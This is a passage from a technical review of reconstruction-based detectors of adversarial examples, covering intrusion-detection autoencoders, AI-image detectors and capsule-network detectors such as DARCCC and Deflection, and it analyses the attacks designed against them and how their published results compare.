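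Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, look at where the reconstruction error falls as well as how large it is. Their first detector computes the share of the total error in the 32 timing columns and flags the traffic if this share reaches 0.160. On security cameras, the average share was about 0.04 for clean traffic and 0.32 for PANDA's traffic. A second detector trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone and uses its error as the score.

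In a test on 78,116 windows of traffic, half of them adversarial, the first detector caught 99.7% of the attacks and raised two false alarms. The second caught 98.6% in a smaller test of 2,684 windows and raised one false alarm. But on one device, a smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of the disguised port scans and 24% of the disguised service probes. The recordings of these attacks must be short, since the detector missed only 111 windows in the whole test.

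Bunzel and Siwakoti designed both detectors around timing, the only thing that PANDA changes, and they assume that the attacker does not know the detectors exist. They acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields could avoid detection. The first score also looks easy to evade, because an attacker can lower the timing columns' share of the error by raising the error in other columns, without changing the timing. If the error were spread evenly over all 235 columns, the timing columns would hold 32/235 of it, or 0.136, which is below the threshold. The total error must still be small enough to get past the intrusion system.

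The perturbations are also fragile, because real packets need timestamps that move forward in whole microseconds. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the adversarial traffic to a packet file and read it back, the autoencoder's error returned almost to its value for the undisguised attack. They tested the first detector on the unsaved version, which could not yet be sent as real traffic, and the second on the saved version, which had already lost much of its disguise. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the detectors recognise PANDA's traces, but they are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against a disguise that survives on a real network.

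### Detectors of AI-generated images

A separate line of work uses reconstruction error to tell generated pictures from photographs, whether or not anyone has perturbed them. An image generator's own autoencoder tends to copy that generator's pictures better than it copies photographs, so a low error marks an image as generated. An attacker therefore wants to raise the error, whereas MagNet's attacker has to keep it low.

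In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (August 2026) found that faint perturbations could raise the reconstruction error enough to make generated images pass as real. Three detectors became unreliable, and perturbations made with one autoencoder often worked against detectors that used another. The experiments used only 300 generated and 100 real images, and covered detectors that use the error directly, without a trained classifier.

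Evidence on diffusion-based versions conflicts. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) reported that rebuilding images with a diffusion model made such detectors more robust, because the model's many steps weaken a perturbation. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reported that attacking the reconstruction process reduced accuracy nearly to the level of guessing. The later result deserves more weight here because its attack targets the step that was supposed to provide the protection. It does not carry over directly to MagNet and its successors, where an attacker must keep the reconstruction error low while preserving the wrong label. However, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker can do both.

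## Rebuilding the input from the predicted class

MagNet's autoencoder rebuilds an image without using the predicted label, so a tiny perturbation that changes the label barely changes the reconstruction error. Researchers at Google Brain tried to fix this with a capsule network, a classifier that keeps a separate description of the image for each class. Their detector rebuilds the image only from the predicted class's description. If the network labels a 4 as a 3, the copy should look like a 3 and match the input badly, however small the perturbation is.

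### How a capsule network labels an image

An ordinary classifier outputs one number per class. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) replaced each number with a capsule, a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents the probability that the class is present, and its direction represents the pose, meaning properties such as a digit's slant, width and stroke thickness.

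For MNIST, two convolutional layers first turn the image into 1,152 small capsules, each with eight numbers that describe one region. Each small capsule i then produces a vote for each class j by multiplying its output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ. The vote is a prediction of the 16 numbers that the capsule for class j should contain. The network adds up the votes with weights cᵢⱼ and rescales the sum:

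$$s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}W_{ij}u_i,\qquad v_j=\frac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$$

The rescaling, known as squashing, shortens the vector sum without changing its direction. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.

The weights come from routing, a procedure that favours votes that agree with one another. Each small capsule starts by dividing its weight equally among the ten classes, 0.1 for each. The network computes the class capsules, takes the dot product of each vote with its class capsule, and shifts weight towards the classes where this product is large. If the product is 2 for class 4 and 0 for the other nine, the weight for class 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.45 and each of the others falls to 0.06. Three rounds of routing gave the best results on MNIST. After the last round, the longest class capsule is the winning capsule, and its class becomes the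 label.

A reconstruction network then learns to redraw the image from the class capsules. It receives 160 numbers, 16 for each class, all set to zero except those for one class. During training, that is the correct class. The position of the 16 remaining numbers therefore identifies the class, and their values give the pose. Sabour and colleagues added this network to improve the classifier, and it cut the error rate on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%. They also changed one number at a time in a capsule to see how the redrawn digit changed. One of the 16 almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled details such as the size of the loop in a 6.

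### A 4 labelled as a 3

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned the reconstruction network into a detector. Nobody knows the correct class of a new image, so the reconstruction network r receives the winning capsule instead. The detector computes

$$d(x)=\|x-r(v_{f(x)})\|_2$$

where f(x) is the predicted class, and flags the image if this distance is above the 95th percentile for clean validation images.

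Suppose that clean digits usually have a distance of about 3 and that the threshold is 4. An attacker changes a 4 so that the network labels it a 3, and the reconstruction network draws a 3. If this drawing and the original 4 differ on 100 pixels, each white in one and black in the other, the distance between them is √100, or 10. The perturbation δ can reduce the distance by no more than its own size:

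$$d(x+\delta)\ \ge\ \|x-r(v_3)\|_2-\|\delta\|_2$$

With a perturbation of L2 size 1.8, the distance is still at least 8.2, so the detector flags the image. A smaller perturbation can reduce the distance by even less, which makes it harder for the attacker to avoid detection, whereas the smallest perturbations were the hardest for MagNet to detect.

The argument depends on the reconstruction network drawing a 3 whenever it receives the 3 capsule. Training does not guarantee this, because the network is given the 3 capsule only for images of 3s. An attacker may find values of the capsule's 16 numbers that produce something else. The later Deflection detector uses a cycle-consistency loss to keep the copy in the predicted class. Frosst and colleagues redrew some images from all ten capsules. Usually only the correct capsule gave a sensible digit for clean images, and no capsule did for images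 attacked with FGSM. The large distance for those attacked images came from a garbled copy rather than a clear drawing of the wrong digit.

An ambiguous digit can also resemble the reconstructions from two different capsules. Sabour and colleagues showed a 5 that their network had labelled a 3. The reconstruction network drew a 5 from one capsule and a 3 from the other, and both resembled the input. A detector that relies on a mismatch between the input and its reconstruction is unlikely to catch such an error.

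### Three models for comparison

A capsule network differs from an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) in many ways, so a good result could have several causes. Qin and colleagues, whose work includes all three researchers behind *DARCCC*, compared three models:

- CapsNet, the capsule network, rebuilds the image from the winning capsule.
- CNN+CR is a convolutional network whose last hidden layer consists of one group of units per class. The sum of a group gives the logit for its class, and the reconstruction network receives only the group for the predicted class.
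- CNN+R is the same convolutional network, but its reconstruction network receives the whole hidden layer.

Comparing CNN+CR with CNN+R isolates the effect of rebuilding from only one class. Comparing CapsNet with CNN+CR shows the effect of the capsule design as a whole, but not which part matters, because votes, routing and squashing all change together. All three models had the same number of parameters and similar error rates on clean images: 0.6% to 0.7% on MNIST, 9.3% to 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 9.3% to 10.7% on SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers).

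### Attacks that ignore the detector

Qin and colleagues first ran standard white-box attacks on the classifiers, with a PGD budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate and then the undetected rate, at a 5% false positive rate.

| Attack on MNIST | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, targeted | 86% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| PGD, untargeted | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
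| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 99% / 2% | 89% / 8% | 100% / 47% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100% / 19% | 100% / 28% | 100% / 63% |

In the PGD rows, CNN+R, which doesn't use the class, does as well as the method, so these results don't show that using the class helps. This is probably because the perturbation is large. A change of 0.3 on all 784 pixels has an L2 size of 8.4, and a reconstruction network trained on clean digits has not learned to reproduce it, so the distance rises whatever the label is.

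The Carlini-Wagner rows are a better test because this attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Rebuilding from one class cuts the undetected rate from 47% to 8% for targeted attacks and from 63% to 28% for untargeted ones. Untargeted attacks escape detection more often, which fits the argument about the 4 and the 3. An attacker who accepts any wrong label usually gets the easiest one to reach, often a similar-looking digit, and a reconstruction of that digit is closer to the input.

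Results were worse on the other two datasets, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), where the PGD budget was 0.1. Targeted PGD attacks on CapsNet had an undetected rate of 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 46% on SVHN. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks reached 68% and 94%, even though the attacker did not know about the detector. CapsNet was not always the best of the three models. For untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, its undetected rate was 51%, compared with 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R.

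The detector also flags images that nobody has attacked. Corrupted MNIST applies 17 distortions, such as blur, fog and scribbled lines, that do not seem to stop people from recognising the digits. CapsNet mislabelled 92% of the images with altered contrast, 91% of those with inverted colours and 84% of those with fog, but the detector flagged essentially all of these mistakes. With altered contrast, CNN+CR mislabelled 33% of all images without the detector flagging them, and CNN+R mislabelled 49% without a flag. CapsNet's highest rate of undetected mistakes was 4.1% of images, for Gaussian blur. On clean digits, CapsNet mislabelled 0.6% of images, and the detector caught about two thirds of these mistakes, leaving 0.2% of images mislabelled and unflagged.

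These figures leave out images that the network labelled correctly but the detector flagged. CapsNet labelled 29% of the frosted images correctly, and CNN+R labelled 64% correctly. A detector that flagged every frosted image would have an undetected rate of zero for both networks, but it would discard more than twice as many correct labels from CNN+R as from CapsNet.

### An attack that also improves the copy

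None of these tests involved an attacker trying to evade the detector. The reconstruction network is differentiable, so such an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the distance d. Frosst and colleagues had tried this in 2018 by adding the distance to the objective of the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. Qin and colleagues developed the idea into the reconstructive attack, R-PGD, which alternates between two updates:

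$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta+c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta-c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\|r(v_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\|_2)\big)$$

The first update raises the classification loss ℓ for the true label y, or, in a targeted attack, raises the probability of the chosen label. The second update brings the image and its copy closer together. The clipping keeps every pixel within the budget ε, c is the step size, and β sets the relative size of the two updates. With c = 0.01 and β = 0.8, the first update moves a pixel by 0.008 and the second by 0.002. If they push a pixel in opposite directions, it still moves 0.006 in the direction of the first update. With β below 0.5, the second update would be larger, and the pixel would move in its direction instead.

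Qin and colleagues found this two-stage version stronger than minimising a single weighted sum. They tuned β for each model and dataset to get the highest undetected rate. The cells again give the success rate and the undetected rate.

| White-box R-PGD | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 50.7% / 33.7% | 98.6% / 68.1% | 95.5% / 71.2% |
| MNIST, untargeted | 88.1% / 37.9% | 99.4% / 87.7% | 95.1% / 70.5% |
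| Fashion-MNIST, targeted | 53.7% / 29.8% | 78.1% / 72.0% | 94.6% / 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | 84.9% / 75.5% | 91.5% / 86.0% | 98.9% / 90.0% |
| SVHN, targeted | 82.0% / 79.2% | 99.0% / 97.9% | 99.5% / 99.3% |
| SVHN, untargeted | 98.9% / 97.5% | 99.9% / 99.5% | 100.0% / 99.9% |

The figures shown here for CNN+CR under targeted attack on Fashion-MNIST come from the paper's appendix. The main table gives 89.8% and 84.4% instead, but the appendix lists that pair for a different attack, so the main table probably contains a copying error.

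On MNIST, the undetected rate for targeted attacks on CapsNet rose from 0% under plain PGD to 33.7%, but the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 50.7%. CapsNet still did better than the convolutional networks in every comparison, although by only about two percentage points for untargeted attacks on SVHN.

CapsNet's lead could come from a network that is harder to fool or from a better detector. To separate the two, we can divide the undetected rate by the success rate, which gives the share of successful attacks that escaped detection. For targeted attacks on MNIST, this share was 66% for CapsNet and 69% for CNN+CR, so the detectors were about equally good and CapsNet was ahead because it was harder to fool. For untargeted attacks, the shares were 43% and 88%, so CapsNet's detector was better. On SVHN, more than 96% of the successful attacks on every model went undetected.

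An attacker who has to use a substitute model does much worse. When Qin and colleagues trained a second network of the same design and used it to generate the attacks, targeted R-PGD on MNIST had an undetected rate of 1.0% for CapsNet, 11.0% for CNN+CR and 4.8% for CNN+R. In this setting, rebuilding from a single class made the convolutional network more vulnerable.

They also tested R-PGD on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a deeper reconstruction network and a capsule network that labelled 92.2% of clean images correctly. CapsNet had a lower undetected rate than a version that rebuilt the image from all ten capsules. DeepCaps, a related network that passes on only the winning capsule as a single vector, fell between the two. Comparing CapsNet with the all-capsule version supports the value of class information more directly than comparing it with CNN+CR, because the all-capsule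 version removes the masking but keeps the capsules.

### Why some pairs of classes are easier to swap

Qin and colleagues measured R-PGD's success rate on Fashion-MNIST for every pair of original and target classes. CapsNet's rates varied widely and were higher for classes that look alike, while the rates for the two convolutional networks varied much less. The researchers take this as a sign that CapsNet's features are closer to human perception, because a network that uses the same features as people should confuse a shirt with a T-shirt more readily than a bag with a sweater.

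The earlier numerical example shows how the distance check could produce this pattern. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can reduce the gap at each pixel by at most 0.3. If the drawing of the target class differs from the original on 100 pixels, a gap of 0.7 remains on each, and the distance falls only from 10 to 7, well above the threshold of 4. If it differs on only 25 pixels, the distance falls from 5 to 3.5, and the image passes. Frosst and colleagues also found in their experiments that attacks with enough weight on the reconstruction to avoid detection often could not change CapsNet's label at all. In their Fashion-MNIST samples, no attack turned a shoe into a pair of trousers.

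Some successful attacks made the image look like the target class. Qin and colleagues randomly sampled undetected SVHN attacks that aimed for a 0 with a budget of 25/255, and many of those against CapsNet looked like zeros. They say a detector is arguably right to let such an image pass. If so, the undetected rates in the table overstate the harm, but by an unknown amount. The researchers judged these images by eye and did not measure how similar the classes were. A later study of the Deflection detector asked people to label the attacked images.

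### Attacking the votes

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that neither capsule nor convolutional networks were more robust in general, which gives reason to doubt that CapsNet's lead comes partly from being harder to fool. They trained both kinds of network to nearly equal accuracy and measured the average L2 change that each attack needed. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a larger change for the capsule network (1.82) than for the convolutional one (1.40). On CIFAR-10, it needed a smaller change for the capsule network (0.23 compared with 0.37). DeepFool also needed a larger change for the capsule network on MNIST and a smaller one on CIFAR-10.

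Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, then designed an attack specifically for capsule networks. The usual approach calculates gradients from the final class capsules, back through the routing. Their Vote-Attack leaves the routing out. It averages the N votes for each class, squashes the average with the squashing function g, and treats the length as the probability of the class:

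$$p_j(x)=\Big\|\,g\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ij}u_i(x)\Big)\Big\|$$

PGD or any other gradient attack then searches for a perturbation that makes these probabilities wrong. The attack uses the shortcut only during this search. The finished image goes through the complete network, including routing, and counts as a success only if that network mislabels it.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the capsule network's robust accuracy (the share of attacked images it still labelled correctly) was 17.3% under PGD through the class capsules and 4.83% under PGD through the votes, the Vote-Attack. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, fell to 0%. On SVHN, the capsule network's robust accuracy was 34.8% when the attack went through the class capsules and 8.1% under the Vote-Attack. Both approaches produced perturbations of about the same size, so perturbation size does not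 explain the difference.

Gu and colleagues conjecture that routing hides useful gradients from the attacker. Routing recalculates its weights several times for every image, and the gradient through all these steps may point in a poor direction even when a damaging perturbation exists nearby. Security researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and it has made many defences look stronger than they were. The experiment fits the conjecture but does not prove it, because the Vote-Attack changes the attacker's objective as well as removing the routing, and the choice of objective strongly affects the result. When Gu and colleagues calculated a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses, the network kept a robust accuracy of 43.3%, far more than under the usual attack. A more direct test would keep the objective and approximate only the gradient through the routing, but they considered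 this difficult.

After adversarial training, the capsule network had a robust accuracy of 43.7% on CIFAR-10 under the Vote-Attack, and ResNet-18 had 43.9% under ordinary PGD. The capsule network was no longer more robust, and it was less accurate on clean images (75.0% compared with 79.5%).

Gu and colleagues also combined the Vote-Attack with the reconstructive attack and used it against the 2020 detector. On Fashion-MNIST, the untargeted attack's success rate against CapsNet rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, and its undetected rate rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. In the same experiment, the undetected rate was 81.2% for CNN+CR and 92.1% for CNN+R, so CapsNet no longer had the lowest undetected rate of the three. On MNIST, the undetected rate for CapsNet rose from 57.8% to 67.1%.

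The two groups report different baselines for untargeted PGD against CapsNet on MNIST. Qin and colleagues reported a 99% success rate and a 0% undetected rate, while Gu and colleagues measured 77.9% and 33.1%. The lower success rate suggests that Gu and colleagues' attack used fewer steps or smaller changes, and smaller changes would be harder to detect from the reconstruction distance. If so, the 0% in the original table depended on the attacker using the budget carelessly.

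Later work doesn't settle what routing contributes. *RobCaps* (2023) found capsule networks more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but routing added little to this. That is hard to reconcile with the conjecture, because routing that hides gradients should make a network look more robust in ordinary tests. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) removed the components one at a time. Class-conditional reconstruction and squashing made single units correspond to visible properties of a digit, while routing weakened this effect. An ordinary convolutional network with reconstruction and squashing added did better than the capsule network. Their tests covered rotated, shifted and overlapping digits but not adversarial robustness, because the contest between attacks and defences made a firm conclusion difficult.

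Researchers still test new capsule networks with weak attacks. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports that its largest model keeps high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and ten steps of BIM. In the Vote-Attack experiments, ten steps of BIM were too few to converge and left the capsule network with 24.4% robust accuracy, about five times its accuracy under PGD on the votes.

### Pixel distance and backgrounds

The detector uses L2 distance to measure similarity, both when training the reconstruction network and when flagging images. Frosst and colleagues warned in 2018 that two images can show nearly the same thing and still be far apart in L2 distance, and gave CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as examples. By 2020, Qin and colleagues thought that L2 distance roughly matched similarity in meaning on all four of their datasets, including CIFAR-10, but might not on ImageNet. They also blamed it for the high rates of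 undetected attacks on SVHN, where they considered it less meaningful than on greyscale digits, and suggested looking for a better measure.

Backgrounds are a more basic problem, because the reconstruction network has to redraw the whole picture from the capsule of one class. This works for a white digit on black, but in a photograph of a dog on a beach, the dog capsule would also have to describe the sand, the sea and any people. Qin and colleagues wrote that attempting this on ImageNet "seems misguided." *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) still describes capsule networks as inherently robust to attacks, but notes that earlier ones struggled with backgrounds and texture.

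As with MagNet, poor copies of clean images can hide an attack. If the network redraws busy backgrounds badly, the designer has to raise the error threshold to let clean images with such backgrounds through. An attacked image with a plain background can then pass, because the wrong digit adds error only where the digit is.

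## The Deflection detector's three checks

The 2019 capsule detector relied on a single number, the distance between an image and the copy rebuilt from its winning capsule. Busy backgrounds raised that distance on clean images, and nothing in training forced the copy to look like the predicted class. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst, Raffel, Cottrell and Hinton redesigned the network and added two checks. They also hoped to end the cycle of stronger defences being broken by new attacks designed for them. Their aim was to "deflect" attacks, meaning that an attacker could evade the detector only by making the image look like the class the attacker wanted.

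### Capsules for the background

The Deflection network has one class capsule for each class, and the winning capsule sets the label, as before. It also has background capsules, which are not used to choose the label. The reconstruction network receives the winning class capsule and the background capsules, with zeros in place of the losing class capsules. Below, r_j(x) is the copy of image x that the reconstruction network makes from the capsule for class j and the background capsules.

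In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the background capsules can describe the sand and the sea, so the dog capsule only has to describe the dog. Copies of clean images should then be more accurate, which lets the designer set a lower threshold on the distance between an image and its copy.

The extra capsules receive information from the whole image, so they could end up encoding the dog as well. The reconstructions from the dog capsule and the cat capsule would then be almost identical, and both would match the input, so a match would not indicate whether the label is right. The 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10 show that this danger is real, because the capsule network that reconstructed images from all ten class capsules detected attacks worse than the one that used only the winning capsule. A network with background capsules lies between those two designs, and it needs some pressure to keep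 class information in the class capsules.

### Training the copy to keep its label

That pressure comes from the cycle-consistency loss. During training, the network makes a copy of the image from one class capsule, runs the copy through the classifier, and incurs a penalty if the classifier does not assign it to that capsule's class. With c for the class, f for the classifier and ℓ for the classification loss, the penalty is

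$$\ell_{\mathrm{cyc}}(x)=\ell\big(f(r_c(x)),\,c\big)$$

and the whole training objective has the form

$$L(x)=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\|x-r_c(x)\|_2+0.0005\,\ell_{\mathrm{cyc}}(x)$$

where y is the true label and λ is the weight on the reconstruction error. For a training image that the network labels correctly, c and y are the same class.

With a weight of 0.0005, a copy's loss contributes very little to the total. If ℓ is the cross-entropy and the classifier assigns equal probability to ten classes, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. A copy classified this way adds only about 0.001 to the total, while an original image adds the full 2.3.

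When the researchers trained the network without the small loss term, the classifier gave 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images a different label from their copies, probably because it had learned from sharp photographs and the copies were blurred. A detector that flags every such disagreement would reject about a third of clean images, so the cycle check is unusable on CIFAR-10 without this term.

Training can lower the cycle-consistency loss in more than one way. The reconstruction network might learn to draw the features that people associate with the class, as the designers intend. The classifier might learn to tolerate blur. Or the reconstruction network might add a faint pattern that makes the classifier label the copy "dog" when a person would not see one, which would be an adversarial perturbation made by the defence itself. The loss does not distinguish between these outcomes, because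 only the classifier evaluates the copy. A low loss is therefore not evidence that the copies look right to people, and a designer should inspect copies made from the wrong capsules as well as from the right ones.

### Global threshold, local best and cycle consistency

The detector applies three checks to each image and flags it if any of them fires.

The global threshold check is the 2019 detector. It fires if the copy from the winning capsule is too far from the image:

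$$\|x-r_{f(x)}(x)\|_2>\theta$$

The local-best check makes a copy from every class capsule in turn and fires if some other class gives a closer copy than the predicted one:

$$\arg\min_j\|x-r_j(x)\|_2\neq f(x)$$

The cycle-consistency check passes the winning capsule's copy back through the classifier and fires if the label changes:

$$f\big(r_{f(x)}(x)\big)\neq f(x)$$

The local-best check relies on a pattern that Qin and colleagues had already found. On clean MNIST digits, reconstructions from the correct capsule were much closer to the input than those from the other nine. The 2019 detector did not use this pattern at test time because it used only the winning capsule's reconstruction.

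The local-best check fixes a weakness of global thresholds, which apply a single θ to every image. An image with a cluttered background may have a large reconstruction error whichever capsule it is reconstructed from, while an image of a plain object may have a small one. The local-best check compares the errors for different classes on the same image, so whatever makes that image hard to reconstruct affects all the classes and largely cancels.

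The local-best check also amounts to a second classifier, since choosing the class whose copy fits best is a way to label an image. Schott and colleagues used a related method as a defence for MNIST in 2018. In 2019, Qin and colleagues noted that their own method labels the image first and then rebuilds it, which avoids the extra computation that Schott's method needs for classification. The local-best check brings back some of that computation. It requires ten copies per image on CIFAR-10 and would require a thousand on the standard version of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The cycle-consistency check requires one more run of the classifier.

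The cycle-consistency check resembles MagNet's divergence check but compares only the predicted labels of the input and its copy, so it needs no temperature or threshold. MagNet's autoencoder does not use the predicted label, so if a 4 is perturbed to be classified as a 3, its copy should still be a 4, and the classifier's answer should change. The Deflection network makes its copy from the capsule for the wrong class, 3. If it draws a clear 3, as intended, the classifier will label the copy a 3 and the check will miss the attack. The check is useful when the network instead draws something like a 4 from that capsule.

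### A 4 attacked into a 3

An invented example with three classes (3, 4 and 9) shows how the checks' roles differ. The threshold θ is 4.0. Each row gives the distance between the image and the copy made from each capsule.

| Image | Label | Error from capsule 3 | Error from capsule 4 | Error from capsule 9 | Label of the winning copy | Checks that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 4 | 4 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4 | None |
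| Attacked 4, copy resembles a 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 4 | Local best, cycle consistency |
| Attacked 4, copy is a clear 3 | 3 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3 | Global threshold, local best |
| Untidy clean 4 | 4 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4 | Local best |

The clean 4 passes all three checks. The capsule for 4 gives a reconstruction error of 3.0, which is below the threshold and lower than the error from any other capsule, and the classifier also labels the reconstruction a 4.

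In the second row, the attacker has found a perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a 3 and also puts unusual values into the capsule for 3. From these values, the reconstruction network draws a shape close to the original 4. The error is 3.8, so the global threshold misses the attack. Reconstructing from the capsule for 4 gives a slightly lower error of 3.3, so the local-best check fires. The cycle-consistency check also fires, because the reconstruction from the capsule for 3 has the shape of a 4 without the attacker's faint pattern, and the classifier labels it a 4.

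In the third row, the reconstruction network works as intended and produces a proper 3. The classifier also labels the copy a 3, but the copy is 8.4 away from the input image of a 4, which is more than twice the threshold.

To pass every check, the attacker needs a copy that the classifier labels a 3, that lies within 4.0 of the attacked image, and that fits this image better than the copies from the capsules for 4 and 9. If the classifier labels the copy correctly, the copy looks like a 3. If pixel distance reflects appearance, the attacked image also looks like a 3, and the label is no longer a mistake. The argument for deflection depends on both conditions, and either can fail. An attacker might carry the adversarial pattern over into the copy, so that the classifier mislabels it as it did the input. Two images can also be close in L2 distance but show different things, particularly when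 most of their pixels belong to a shared background.

The last row shows a false positive. This 4 has a nearly closed top, and the capsule for 9 rebuilds it slightly better than the capsule for 4 does. The detector therefore flags the image, even though nobody attacked it and the label is correct.

### Setting a threshold when two checks have none

Only the global threshold check has a setting, θ, that the designer can adjust after training. The local-best and cycle-consistency checks return yes or no, and their false alarm rate on clean images is fixed once the network is trained. The designer therefore has to count those false alarms before choosing θ.

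Suppose there are 5,000 clean validation images and the target false positive rate is 5%, or 250 images. If the two fixed checks together flag 120 of them, the reconstruction error check can flag only 130 of the remaining 4,880. The designer sorts those 4,880 by reconstruction error and places θ just below the 130th largest error. Placing θ at the 95th percentile of all 5,000 errors, as in 2019, would not account for the 120 images already flagged and could raise the total false positive rate to as much as 7.4%.

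The fixed checks also keep the false positive rate in this example at or above 2.4%, however high θ is. A service that is rarely attacked needs a far lower rate. Without the cycle-consistency loss, the rate on CIFAR-10 would be at least 33.46%.

A designer who needs a lower false-positive rate could loosen the two checks. The local-best check could flag an input only if another class wins by more than a set margin, such as 0.5. The untidy 4 would then pass, but so would the attacked 4 in the second row, where the capsule for 4 wins by exactly 0.5. Only the cycle-consistency check would catch that attack. That check could likewise flag an input only if the classifier's probability for the original label falls below a chosen level.

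### Results on clean and attacked images

The network labelled 96.5% of clean images correctly on SVHN and 92.6% on CIFAR-10. The 2019 capsule network was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 and less accurate on SVHN. Designing the new network for detection therefore did not reduce its accuracy, although the improvement on SVHN may have come from something other than the new capsules.

At a 5% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, the undetected rate was 4.6% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ignores the detector, and 28.9% for CC-PGD, which the researchers designed against their own defence. The 4.6% is encouraging because the Carlini-Wagner attack had been the hardest of the standard attacks for the 2019 detector. Its very small perturbations leave the image looking like its true class, so the true class's capsule should still give the best copy. The local-best check handles this case well, which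 may explain part of the improvement.

The 28.9% needs more care. It is a share of all attempts, and only 46.8% of the attempts made the classifier give the target label. Out of 1,000 attempts:

- 532 failed to produce the target label,
- 179 produced it and were flagged,
- 289 produced it and escaped.

The three checks together missed 289 (62%) of the 468 CC-PGD attacks that fooled the classifier. The classifier provided most of the protection, because more than half of the attempts failed to make it predict the chosen label.

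Some of the 532 failed attempts still made the network misclassify the image. If the attacker aims for "truck" and the network labels a photograph of a cat "ship", the attempt counts as a failure even though the label is wrong.

### Where the rivals' figures come from

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* compares its undetected rate of 28.9% with rates of 97.8% and 98.4% for two earlier detectors. It took those two rates from *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) without rerunning the detectors. The 2019 paper had tested them on a ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network.

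One of the detectors was a statistical test that Roth and colleagues had presented earlier in 2019. It adds random noise to an input and measures how the logits change. If the input is adversarial, the noise tends to push the logits back towards the true class. *Are Odds Really Odd?* adapted this method into the second detector by replacing the statistical test with a trained classifier. The attack on both creates adversarial images whose logits resemble those of clean images. It reduced detection at a 5% false positive rate to about 2.2% of attacks for the statistical test and 1.6% for the trained version. The figures in the comparison are 100% minus these rates.

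The subtraction overstates the gap because the 28.9%, unlike a detection rate, also counts every attack that failed to fool the classifier as a success for the defence. Counting only successful attacks on the Deflection network raises that figure to 62%, compared with roughly 98%. The Deflection detector still does better, but by about 36 percentage points rather than about 69.

The two papers also use different networks and attacks. Their "Carlini-Wagner" results are not directly comparable, because *Are Odds Really Odd?* uses the name for PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function and an L-infinity budget, whereas the 4.6% for the Deflection detector comes from the original L2 attack.

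The most important difference between the 97.8% and the 28.9% is who ran the attacks. Outsiders trying to break Roth and colleagues' detector produced the first figure, and the Deflection detector's own designers produced the second. In Roth and colleagues' own evaluation, their detector caught 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but the outside attack reduced detection to about 2%. A fair comparison would match that 2% with the Deflection detector's detection rate against outside attackers, or the 99% with the rate its designers measured.

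### What CC-PGD optimises

CC-PGD alternates between two updates, as the reconstructive attack of 2019 did. One pushes the classifier towards the target class t. The other now has to deal with the new checks as well as the distance. In outline, for the attacked image x′, it lowers

$$J(x')=\alpha_1\|x'-r_t(x')\|_2+\alpha_2\,B(x')+\alpha_3\,\ell\big(f(r_t(x')),t\big)$$

The α₁ term reduces the distance that the global threshold check measures. B(x′) penalizes cases where another class gives a better copy than the target class, which would trigger the local-best check. The α₃ term makes the classifier assign the copy to the target class, so that the cycle-consistency check passes.

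The researchers found that the penalty for the local-best check made the attack weaker, so they set α₂ to zero. The attack they report therefore does not include a term for that check. It may still pass the check, because reducing the target class's error through the α₁ term also makes that class more likely to have the smallest error.

Dropping a term that hurts is a sensible choice within one set of experiments, but the finding is a warning sign about the attack. An attacker has to pass the local-best check to escape. Information about that check should help, provided that the attack uses it well. If it hurts, the likely fault is in the form of the penalty, its weight or the search, and a better version may exist. A penalty that always pushes up the errors of the nine other classes, for example, would waste the small pixel budget on classes that pose no threat. One alternative follows Carlini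 and Wagner's attack on MagNet, where each detector's term was zero unless that detector would fire:

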